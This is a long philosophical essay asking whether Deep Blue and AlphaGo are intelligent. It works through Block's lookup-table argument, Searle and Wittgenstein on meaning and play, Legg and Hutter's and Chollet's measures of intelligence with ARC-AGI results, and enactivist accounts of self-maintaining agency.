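Block also gives a chess example, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was a true story. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. He looks like a genius, but in effect the grandmasters are playing each other.

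Block says in a note that a machine of this kind would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers behind it, so copying is not the whole explanation. In his view, the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. He thinks that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles of problem solving and learning, but he admits that he can't say much more about what this is. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. His explanation seems hard to apply to chess, where a table and a grandmaster could play exactly the same moves.

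A chess version of Block's machine would store a good answer to everything an opponent might do. It needs only one answer to each of the opponent's moves, so the number of lines it must store depends only on the opponent's choices. With 40 turns and about 35 possible moves at each, that is 35⁴⁰, or about 6 × 10⁶¹ lines. If each line took one atom, the table would fit in the observable universe, which has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, but not on the Earth, which has about 10⁵⁰. Storing all of the roughly 10¹²³ lines of play in the same way would take 10⁴³ universes.

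Block estimates that an hour's conversation would take roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, but he replies that the size does not matter. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his example only has to be possible in principle. That seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from the argument about real machines. Nobody can build the complete chess table, so a real machine that keeps playing well in positions nobody has prepared must be doing something besides looking up answers. Its good play is therefore still evidence of richer processing, even if good play and intelligence are not the same thing.

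Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, which is close to van Gelder's view. Block considers adding this to the definition, so that sensible behaviour counts as intelligent only if the system produces it without such an explosion. He answers that anyone who adds this condition has already accepted his point, because it concerns what happens inside the system. The condition is also ambiguous. If an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our minds may only postpone it for long enough to get by. If postponing it is enough, some cut-down version of his table might qualify too. Deep Blue only postponed it, because pruning slowed the growth of the tree but each extra move of depth still multiplied the work.

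### Lyre's verdicts on Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Lyre applies Block's argument to both machines and gets different results. He finds it immediately obvious that Deep Blue "doesn't really play chess", because it won by calculating "a huge look-up tree of possible moves" and relied on knowledge that experts had built in. He thinks the objection is much weaker against AlphaGo, which learned for itself and is largely free of programmed instructions about how to play. Its engineers know its internal structure only in outline, so he doesn't think Block's argument can easily settle the question for AlphaGo.

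The phrase "look-up tree" blurs the difference between looking an answer up and working it out, and Block's argument depends on that difference. Two parts of Deep Blue, its opening book and its endgame tables, do work like his machine. Computers worked out the tables' results backwards from the end of the game, so no person had thought of them, but Block's note about the cosmic accident implies that this doesn't matter.

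Deep Blue's search, unlike Block's machine, builds its tree during the game from positions that nobody has stored. When Deep Blue made its famous bishop move in 1997, its prepared material had run out. Nobody at IBM had thought of that move, whereas Block's programmers could say which of them had thought of the pun. The argument therefore applies to Deep Blue's first nine moves in that game, and perhaps to part of the next ten, when the machine was drawing on a summary of grandmaster games, but not to the moves after that.

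Another reason Lyre gives for his verdict is that Deep Blue does not operate as human players do, since they lack the computing power to go through so many combinations and have to rely on trained intuition. Block would not accept this. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do although their minds work on different principles, and he says that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. Block's argument excludes only one very simple kind of processing. When he describes how people might build a machine whose intelligence was its own, he mentions mechanisms for solving problems as well as for learning, and Deep Blue's search is at least a candidate for a problem-solving mechanism of this kind. It may still lack the richness Block has in mind, but he gives no way of measuring that, so his argument does not settle the question.

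Learning alone does not answer the objection in AlphaGo's case, since a program could learn by memorising a table. The first version of AlphaGo's value network did something like this when it memorised its training games. The version that replaced it could also evaluate new positions, which a table could not do. Deep Blue's evaluation function had this ability too, since it scored positions that its designers had never seen.

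Learning makes more difference to where the machine's judgement comes from. People decided what Deep Blue should look for in a position, whereas AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions from games against itself. AlphaGo therefore deserves more of the credit for its play than Deep Blue does. This is a good reason to rank AlphaGo higher, but the difference between them is one of degree.

### Meaning inside a game

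Lyre also asks whether a machine like AlphaGo grasps what its symbols mean. He distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The word "tree" refers to something outside language, and grammar alone can't tell anyone what that is. A knight in chess gets its meaning from its role in the game, which the rules define, and the piece only has to look different from the others. Go stones don't refer to anything outside the game either, so if AlphaGo has learned the roles they play, Lyre thinks it has everything essential to their meaning in the game. He credits Deep Blue with this kind of meaning too, which fits badly with the chess room and his claim that Deep Blue does not really play chess.

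This makes the chess room a weaker argument than the Chinese room. The blog post *jon searle i married a computer* (ImperialViolet, 2002) objects that the man's brain would start to recognise patterns, that he would become quite good, and that at some point it would be hard to deny he was really playing chess. The man in the Chinese room may never learn from his symbols that one of them stands for hamburgers, however long he shuffles them, but the man in the chess room could in principle reconstruct the whole game from his. He would then lack only its name, its history and the knowledge that someone outside was trying to beat him.

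Searle could fairly reply that this man uses his own mind to work out the game, which is more than following the program. Lyre's distinction shows that the symbols have a meaning that does not depend on anything outside the game, but it does not show that the machine understands that meaning. Even if a machine responded to every detail of a knight's role, Searle would still say that it doesn't know what a knight is.

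Lyre looks for evidence inside the networks. DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player uses a racket and a ball to knock down a wall. It found the trick of tunnelling through the wall and sending the ball behind it. DQN received only pixels, but Lyre suggests that it may still have had concepts of the racket, ball and wall, in the sense of roles, if it recognised stable patterns in the pixels and linked them to regular behaviour. Only experiments on a network's internal workings can show whether it does this.

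### Whether Deep Blue was playing at all

Some critics think it doesn't matter how the machines choose their moves, because machines cannot take part in games. A blogger argues in *Player Hatin'* (2007) that chess is inherently social and needs two or more participants who mean to play it. Suppose two people who have never heard of chess move the pieces on a board at random, and by chance every move is legal. They are not playing chess, so playing must take more than making the right movements. The blogger allows that a savant who calculated by brute force, as Deep Blue did, would be playing, but holds that Deep Blue wasn't, because it had no intentions and could not represent anything.

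Lyre draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that rules exist only within a shared public practice. Wittgenstein imagines a god who creates an exact copy of part of England in a wilderness for two minutes. A man there does just what an English mathematician does when he calculates. As Lyre reads the story, the man is not calculating, because he has no part in the practice of mathematics. Lyre concludes that AlphaGo likewise does not play Go, because it has no part in that game's practice.

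Lyre is less strict about translation programs, however, and says they have an indirect social grounding because they learn from texts written by members of a language community. He gives AlphaGo no such grounding, but by the same reasoning it should have some, because it first learned from games between members of the Go community. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, is a better example for his view.

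In *Why the Deep Blues?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that chess is a little like poker, because players stare each other down and try to look confident. The machine did lack this social part of the game, and Lanier thinks this is where Kasparov lost, by seeing "a sinister stone face" where there was nothing at all. But people who play chess by post can't stare at each other either, and they are certainly playing chess.

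The best reply to the blogger is that his definition implies Kasparov was not playing chess either. If chess needs at least two participants who mean to play, and Deep Blue was not one, then there was no chess game in New York. Yet even Searle insists that Kasparov was playing. The example of the random movers does not support the blogger's definition, because their moves were legal by luck. Deep Blue's circuits generated legal moves and its search compared the positions they led to, so it would have answered a different move by Kasparov with a suitable reply.

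The blogger could say that Kasparov was playing by himself against a device, like someone hitting a tennis ball against a wall. He would then have to admit that a person can play chess without a second player. Solitaire is the obvious example of a game for one, but he puts off discussing it and never returns to it. He could still insist that a player must intend to play. But then his argument would no longer depend on the social nature of games, and his reason for excluding Deep Blue would be Searle's, that nothing in the machine is about chess except as its users interpret it.

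## The view that intelligence is breadth and the capacity to learn

McDermott faulted Deep Blue for being narrow, and the idea behind this criticism is much older than computers. As van Gelder explains, the philosopher René Descartes proposed two tests in his *Discourse on Method* of 1637 for telling a real person from a machine built to imitate one. The first is to talk to it. Descartes thought a machine could never give a fitting reply to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second is to see how many different things it can do. He thought a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because it can only do the jobs it was designed for. Van Gelder's modern example is a machine that shears sheep better than any person but cannot knit a jumper or make a cup of tea.

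Descartes thought that people pass both tests because they have reason, a "universal instrument" that they can apply to anything. Deep Blue and AlphaGo fail both, since neither can hold a conversation or even play draughts.

Descartes concluded that a machine which fails the tests is acting without understanding, so he did not separate understanding from intelligence. Van Gelder does not think the tests are decisive, because he believes something can be really intelligent without conversation or a wide range of skills. He is right that being unable to make tea does not cancel out an ability to play chess. But unlike a single skill, a wide range of unrelated skills is hard to explain without some general ability behind it. Researchers have since tried to turn this idea into a measurement.

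### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives information and acts on it, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a game or a maze. The environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

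Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter write π for the agent, which they treat as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward in the same way. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. They only admit environments where this total cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

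K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, each weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

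Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so they must be weighted. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Under this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns, as people do, score higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

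Suppose only three environments existed, with invented complexities of 3 for chess, 4 for Go and 2 for a maze. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/16 and 1/4. A chess specialist that scores 1 at chess and 0 at the others gets 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.5 at each gets 0.5 × (1/8 + 1/16 + 1/4), or about 0.22, so it ranks higher even though the specialist is much better at chess. But a maze specialist would get 0.25 and rank above both. The formula gives more weight to success in simple environments, and breadth raises an agent's score only because there are so many of them.

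The rules of real chess take far more than three bits to describe. If the shortest description took 1,000 bits, flawless chess would add less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ to a machine's score. Legg and Hutter accordingly rate Deep Blue "very low". They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, and takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten. Deep Blue would always beat this program at chess, but the program would learn simple regularities in a great many environments where Deep Blue could do nothing. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

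AlphaGo ranks about as low by the same reasoning. AlphaZero is harder to place because each of its networks is trained for one game, while its algorithm can learn several. But the algorithm needs the rules of each game, and an agent in Legg and Hutter's scheme receives only observations and rewards. MuZero fits the scheme better because it doesn't need to be given the rules.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real machine. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that does a given job, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for finding out which. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, try to turn this into a practical test, which they admit is not straightforward.

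Even with a better approximation, the scores would still depend on the reference machine. If its language had a very short command for chess, the complexities in the example might be 1 for chess and 4 each for Go and the maze. The chess specialist would then score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.31. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change the ranking and that nobody has found an elegant solution. They expect the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which seems plausible but is unproven.

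They also accept the consequence that troubled Block. If a gigantic table of stored answers did well in enough environments, they would count it as highly intelligent, because they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results. They answer Searle similarly, saying that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. So a high Υ would show that a machine was intelligent in their sense, but not whether it understood anything.

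### Chollet on skill that somebody bought

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that it matters how a system acquired its skill. He argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by building in their own knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. In both cases, the machine may perform superbly but be unable to cope with anything new.

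This gives Chollet an answer to the complaint about the AI effect. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same ability in a machine that reached that level in another way. Chollet thinks people who complain about moving goalposts confuse the process of intelligence, which went on in the engineers' heads, with the chess program it produced. He calls such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

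He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For each task, a system's score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Chollet measures everything below the line against the length of the shortest program that does the task well. Priors are the share of that solution which the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, and a slow learner that needs the same lesson many times is charged for every repetition. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the training situations supply, so that the learner has to bridge the gap itself.

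In three invented cases, each learner ends with a skill of 1, so its score is the share of the solution it works out for itself divided by the sum of what was built in and what it took in from practice. A newcomer starts with 0.2 of the solution, takes in 0.3 from practice and works out the other 0.5, so it scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. A machine that starts with 0.9 built in takes in another 0.05 and has only 0.05 left to work out, so it scores about 0.05. A third machine has only 0.1 built in, but it practises so long and learns so slowly that its experience adds up to 4.9. By then it has met nearly every situation that will come up, so only 0.1 is left to work out and it scores 0.02. Built-in knowledge and extra practice can each lower the score in two ways, by increasing the denominator and by leaving less to generalise, which reduces the numerator.

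Chollet puts Deep Blue at one extreme, as a system made up entirely of built-in knowledge. That is slightly too strong, since many of its weights came from master games, but its designers did this work themselves before the machine played. AlphaGo and AlphaZero got their skill mostly from data. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

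Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't fit self-play very well. It measures information and ignores computing time, and the games a program plays against itself contain almost no information that couldn't be worked out from its code and the rules, given unlimited time. So what a program learns from self-play might count as priors rather than experience. The score is low either way, because priors and experience are both in the denominator.

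Chollet's example of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, is better evidence than arithmetic that this kind of skill can be brittle. The program trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

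On this account, AlphaZero's trained chess player is what Chollet calls a skill program, which has no intelligence of its own. The training algorithm is the candidate for intelligence, because it turned the rules of three different games into skill. It deserves more credit than Deep Blue, though not much, because its range was narrow and it needed many games to learn. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been used outside board games. MuZero, from the same year, added only video games to that range.

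Chollet also rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He points out that people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb a computer could follow when asked for the longest route. He concludes that human intelligence is broad only across the kinds of task that matter to humans, so anyone measuring intelligence has to specify which tasks the measure covers. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this dependence on human interests, and they admit that people might not rank very high on their scale.

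### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, turns one grid into the other. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the right answer for a new grid, with three tries. No two tasks are the same, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 private so that neither a program nor its makers could prepare for them. The tasks use no language and require only knowledge he believes people are born with, for example that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. He says a typical person can solve most of them without practice.

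ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. The scoring compares the number of actions a system needs with the number needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

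score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes fewer actions than the person gets no bonus. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score.

The best score at the launch was 0.37%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, along with 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the two older grid tests. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, obtained this figure on its semi-private games with its Standard harness, software that connects a model to the game and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The score depends on how many actions a player takes, so 62.7% is not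 the share of games that Astra solved. A player that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human would get the same score.

These conditions greatly affect scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% in a run that kept the reasoning and condensed older material to save space. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's view that such settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. Scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, and some of the rise between July and September may come from better note-keeping.

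Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. Such a harness can supply skill at one game that does not carry over to another. For example, with a hand-crafted harness, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they did not.

Training can also raise skill in less visible ways. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

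### If a general system passes

Suppose that scores keep rising until a general system matches people on every test of this kind. Someone who holds the breadth view could still argue that the system's skill does not reflect a broad capacity to learn, but they would have to explain where the skill came from instead, such as training on very similar puzzles. Without such an explanation, they should accept that the system is intelligent to the degree that the tests measure. They could not object that it only computes, because neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor Chollet's counts computing against a system.

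Passing ARC-AGI-3 would not show that a system meets the demands of Chollet's formula, however. The test penalizes a system for its actions in the game but not for what it learned beforehand, and language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Chollet wrote in 2019 that such tests should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. A model with a high score learns new games efficiently given what it already knows, which is impressive, but it could still be far less efficient than a child once its earlier learning is counted. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the further worry that the tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. The best check is to keep trying quite different tasks, as Descartes recommended.

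General systems also blur the contrast between specialist and generalist, because they can use specialists. In March 2026, ten years after his match with AlphaGo, Lee Sedol returned to the same hotel in Seoul for a demonstration by the company Enhans. The Korea Herald reported that he talked to a system of AI agents, which searched the web, wrote code and produced a working Go program in about 20 minutes. After a brief game, Lee said that it seemed stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. One short game at a company's own event is weak evidence, and the agents had built an existing open-source engine into their program rather than learning Go themselves. On Legg and Hutter's measure this hardly matters, since an agent that can fetch the right tool for each environment will do well in many of them. On Chollet's measure, the agents deserve credit for assembling the program but none for its skill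 at Go, which came from an engine other people had developed.

Success of this kind would not settle the other two questions. Descartes took a wide range of skills as a sign of understanding, but the man in Searle's room could carry out a general system's program without understanding the tasks, just as he could with a chess program. As for goals, Legg and Hutter have the reward come from the environment, and Chollet assumes that a system aims at high skill, adding, "We do not attempt to model why". A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the goal of each game, but the designers chose that goal.

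### Whether breadth can mark a line

The main objection to this view is that breadth comes in degrees. Deep Blue plays one game, AlphaZero's algorithm learned three, MuZero added dozens of video games, and a person can do far more than any of them. If intelligence is breadth, any number of tasks we picked as the line between mere computing and intelligence would seem arbitrary.

Chollet agrees that no point separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones. He describes general intelligence as a spectrum rather than "a binary property" and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person does well at running, swimming and lifting. Fitness has no threshold, but it is real and some people have more of it than others. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) likewise treats general intelligence as a scale of generality. On this view, the question whether Deep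 Blue is intelligent or only computes presents a false choice, because Deep Blue computes, as every program does, and has very little general intelligence.

A program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possible game is at the bottom of the scale. Chollet says that it does not generalise at all, because it never meets anything its maker could not have foreseen. But it would be strange to call every program above the bottom intelligent, since the simple table-keeping program would then qualify, while Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, would be at or near the bottom. Legg and Hutter find their similar ranking reasonable because they set out to measure general intelligence. Van Gelder could reply that they have left out formal intelligence.

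Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he chose his to guide research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, similarly says that efficient learning is surely one manifestation of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably doesn't reduce to it. The breadth view gives good reasons to rank AlphaZero's algorithm above Deep Blue, and people above both. But a difference in kind between a mind and a machine that computes would have to rest on something other than how many things each can do or learn.

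## The view that intelligence starts with a self that maintains itself

Unlike Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a bacterium has to work to stay alive. Some biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists think this is a difference in kind, not just in the number of skills each has. Many of them are enactivists, who describe the mind as something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. They argue that things can go well or badly for a system, from its own point of view, only if its existence depends on what it does. Some conclude that a machine that doesn't meet this condition cannot be intelligent, while others conclude only that it is not an agent.

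### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, for what they thought all living things have in common. An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts and its own boundary. The standard example is a single cell, such as a bacterium. Chemical reactions inside the cell turn food into proteins, fats and other large molecules. Some of the fats form the membrane around the cell, which keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue.

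Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, breaks this circle into three processes. Metabolism makes the cell's large molecules. The proteins among them fold into working shapes only in the tightly regulated fluid inside the cell. Pumps and channels in the membrane regulate that fluid by letting nutrients in and waste out, and metabolism makes the pumps and channels too. The cell has to take in food from outside, but it builds the machinery that turns the food into new cell material.

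A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. But the flame does not make the wax or the wick. Jaeger says that organisms go further than flames and hurricanes because they use energy to build the structures that channel it. A car factory builds complicated structures, but it builds cars rather than more of the factory. Systems that produce something other than themselves are called allopoietic, and a computer that produces chess moves is one.

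Varela thought that a living thing becomes an individual by producing itself and by marking itself off from its surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who has developed Varela's ideas, argues in his 2018 essay *The Enactive Conception of Life* that these two requirements conflict. A bacterium with no barrier could take in every molecule useful for producing itself, but it would dissolve. One that was completely sealed would be as distinct as possible from its surroundings, but it would starve. A bacterium therefore has to keep regulating what it exchanges with the water around it, and Di Paolo sees the beginnings of agency in this regulation.

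The cell is always deteriorating. Its proteins break and its membrane leaks, and only the cell's own continued activity repairs the damage. Enactivists call this condition precariousness.

### How sugar becomes good for a bacterium

Suppose a bacterium such as *E. coli* is swimming in water with more sugar on one side than the other. It swims straight for about a second, then tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new, random direction. It compares the amount of sugar around it now with the amount a few seconds ago. If the amount is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away. To use invented numbers, if it swims at 20 micrometres a second for two seconds towards the sugar and one second away, it ends up 20 micrometres closer to the sugar, although it never picked a direction.

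Sugar is good for this bacterium because the cell uses it to replace the parts it keeps losing. The same sugar does nothing for a stone in the same water, or for a strain of bacteria without the enzymes to break it down, so its chemistry alone doesn't make it food. The bacterium's own organisation supplies a norm, a standard by which things can go well or badly for it, without anyone setting that norm from outside.

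Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that self-production alone cannot make one situation worse than another for the cell itself, because self-production is all-or-nothing. Suppose two cells each hold ten units of energy and die when they have none. One is gaining a unit a minute and the other is losing one. An observer can see that the second cell has ten minutes left, but both cells are currently producing themselves, so by the definition of autopoiesis they are doing equally well. For the second cell's situation to be worse for the cell itself, Di Paolo thinks, the cell must be able to register that it is drifting towards breakdown and do something about it in time. He calls this ability adaptivity. A cell that has it can be in more or less trouble while it is still alive.

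Even with this addition, it is unclear what "good for the bacterium" means. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the enactive idea of value back to Varela's work and finds a problematic ambiguity in how enactivists define it. The phrase could mean that sugar helps the bacterium to last, or that sugar matters to it. Oil is good for a car engine in the first sense, since the engine would seize up without it, but nobody thinks that oil matters to the engine. Enactivists can point out that an engine neither makes its own parts nor looks for oil when it runs low. That difference is real, but a sceptic may still ask why a chemical mechanism that corrects a shortage should make anything matter to the bacterium. Jaeger says that the agency of a bacterium requires neither cognition nor intention.

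### Three conditions for being an agent

In AI, "agent" is a very loose word. A standard textbook applies it to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which would cover a thermostat. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes a definition meant to depend less on the observer. It starts from the idea that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to a goal or norm, and derives three conditions from that idea.

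The first is individuality. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as the bacterium does by making its membrane. People can treat a desk, a pen and a lamp as one "workplace", but nothing about them marks them off from the rest of the office. Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots are individuals only in a similar way, because someone has bolted the parts together and finds the whole useful. They add that if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must, since the chain could end with a person who picks out a robot.

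The second condition is that the agent must be the source of its activity, which they call interactional asymmetry. This is harder to define than it looks. It can't mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can it simply mean that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment, because a man who dives off a cliff and a man who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first split second. Their solution, in slightly simplified notation, is

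dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. The first two lines treat them alike, since the change in each depends on both. The third line distinguishes them, because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, written p, under which they interact. The diver's muscles take him off solid ground, and then he falls under gravity. When a bacterium tumbles, its new direction changes how the sugar around it will rise or fall over the next second. An agent must change the conditions in this way repeatedly, though not necessarily all the time.

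The third condition is that the activity must serve a norm of the agent's own. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's own body, but it serves no norm of theirs, so it isn't an action. A planet has no norms at all, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. A kitten warmed by its mother meets this condition, since getting warmer is good for it by its own standard, but the warming is the mother's action.

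Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, provided that its swimming depends on its metabolism. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and ignores others that it can. The receptors involved respond to molecules outside the cell, whether or not the cell needs food. Swimming towards a useless chemical is a mistake by the standard of the bacterium's own upkeep, so the bacterium still has a norm, but its swimming does not depend on whether it meets that norm. Di Paolo's adaptivity requires that the cell's condition also affect its behaviour.

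Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025) that the conditions do not mention being alive, and she uses them to ask whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, can be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow for norms that people acquire through self-sustaining psychological or cultural ways of life. A machine could therefore qualify in principle.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo under the three conditions

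Neither machine sets the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A person moved Deep Blue's pieces, grandmasters had prepared its openings, and its team changed the program between games. We can count any of these people and their work as part of the player or leave them out, depending on what we want to explain. AlphaGo's boundary is even less clear, since a DeepMind programmer placed its stones and its networks could run on any suitable computers. Factories made the hardware of both machines, and nothing either machine did in a game repaired that hardware or kept it powered.

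The machines come closest to meeting the activity condition. A sacrifice by Deep Blue could open up a closed position and change the game for both sides. In terms of the third equation, the machine's state changed the conditions under which it dealt with its opponent. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is not enough, because a system has to be an individual before it can be the source of anything.

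Deep Blue and AlphaGo fail most clearly on norms, because losing a game threatened neither machine. Winning did not protect them either. IBM retired Deep Blue after it won the rematch, and DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017 after it beat the world's top-ranked player. If engineers had reversed the sign of Deep Blue's evaluation function, it would have played to lose and run just as well, whereas a bacterium that swam away from food instead of toward it would starve.

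AlphaGo has something that resembles adaptivity. Its value network detects when the game is moving towards defeat, and its search looks for moves that will reverse this. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, it found none and resigned. But the limit it was approaching was the end of a game, which brought the machine no closer to breaking down.

Kasparov's life did not depend on the 1997 match either, yet winning was surely his own goal. Enactivists therefore cannot say that a goal belongs to someone only if failing at it would kill them. They can say that Kasparov had a career, habits and a reputation that he had to maintain by playing well, and that these sustained a way of life with its own norms. This reply is plausible, but it moves the source of the norms from metabolism to a learned pattern of activity, which leaves open whether a machine could have such a pattern without a metabolism.

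A critic might also say that natural selection gave the bacterium its tendency to swim towards sugar, much as training gave AlphaGo its tendency to choose winning moves. That is a fair account of where the two tendencies came from, but the enactivist's distinction is about whether each system's present behaviour keeps it in existence. A bacterium that avoids food stops existing, while a copy of AlphaGo trained to lose would last as long as one trained to win. A company may delete a program that performs badly, and then the program's existence does depend on its performance, but it is still the company that maintains the program.

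### The case against agency in present AI

Jaeger uses the comparison with living things to argue against artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the whole range of human intellectual abilities. His requirements for general intelligence include reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, coping with ill-defined situations, finding new ways to represent what one knows, and setting one's own goals. He argues that only a natural agent can set its own goals, that natural agency depends on autopoiesis, and that no current AI system is autopoietic. He would like to rename the field of AI "algorithmic mimicry".

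Jaeger's main evidence is that computers separate software from hardware. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, so the code helps to build the machinery that runs it, whereas a chess program doesn't build its own chips. Jaeger adds that people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance, but an organism has to keep using energy to persist. This contrast is less sharp than he makes it, because laboratories routinely freeze bacteria for years and then revive them. A defender of Jaeger could answer that the freezer preserves the cell during those years, and that the cell has to maintain itself again as soon as it thaws.

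Recent systems have weakened another part of Jaeger's argument. He holds that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is well defined and nothing is hidden, and he names chess and Go as typical tasks at which they beat us. Organisms live in a "large world" and must first work out what the problem is. He saw no realistic prospect of algorithms coping with ill-defined problems. But MuZero already had to learn how its games worked, and the latest language models have made great progress on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover what counts as winning. Jaeger could reply that the designers of those games had still defined everything in advance, which would support his claim about where the goals come from but not his claim about what algorithms can do.

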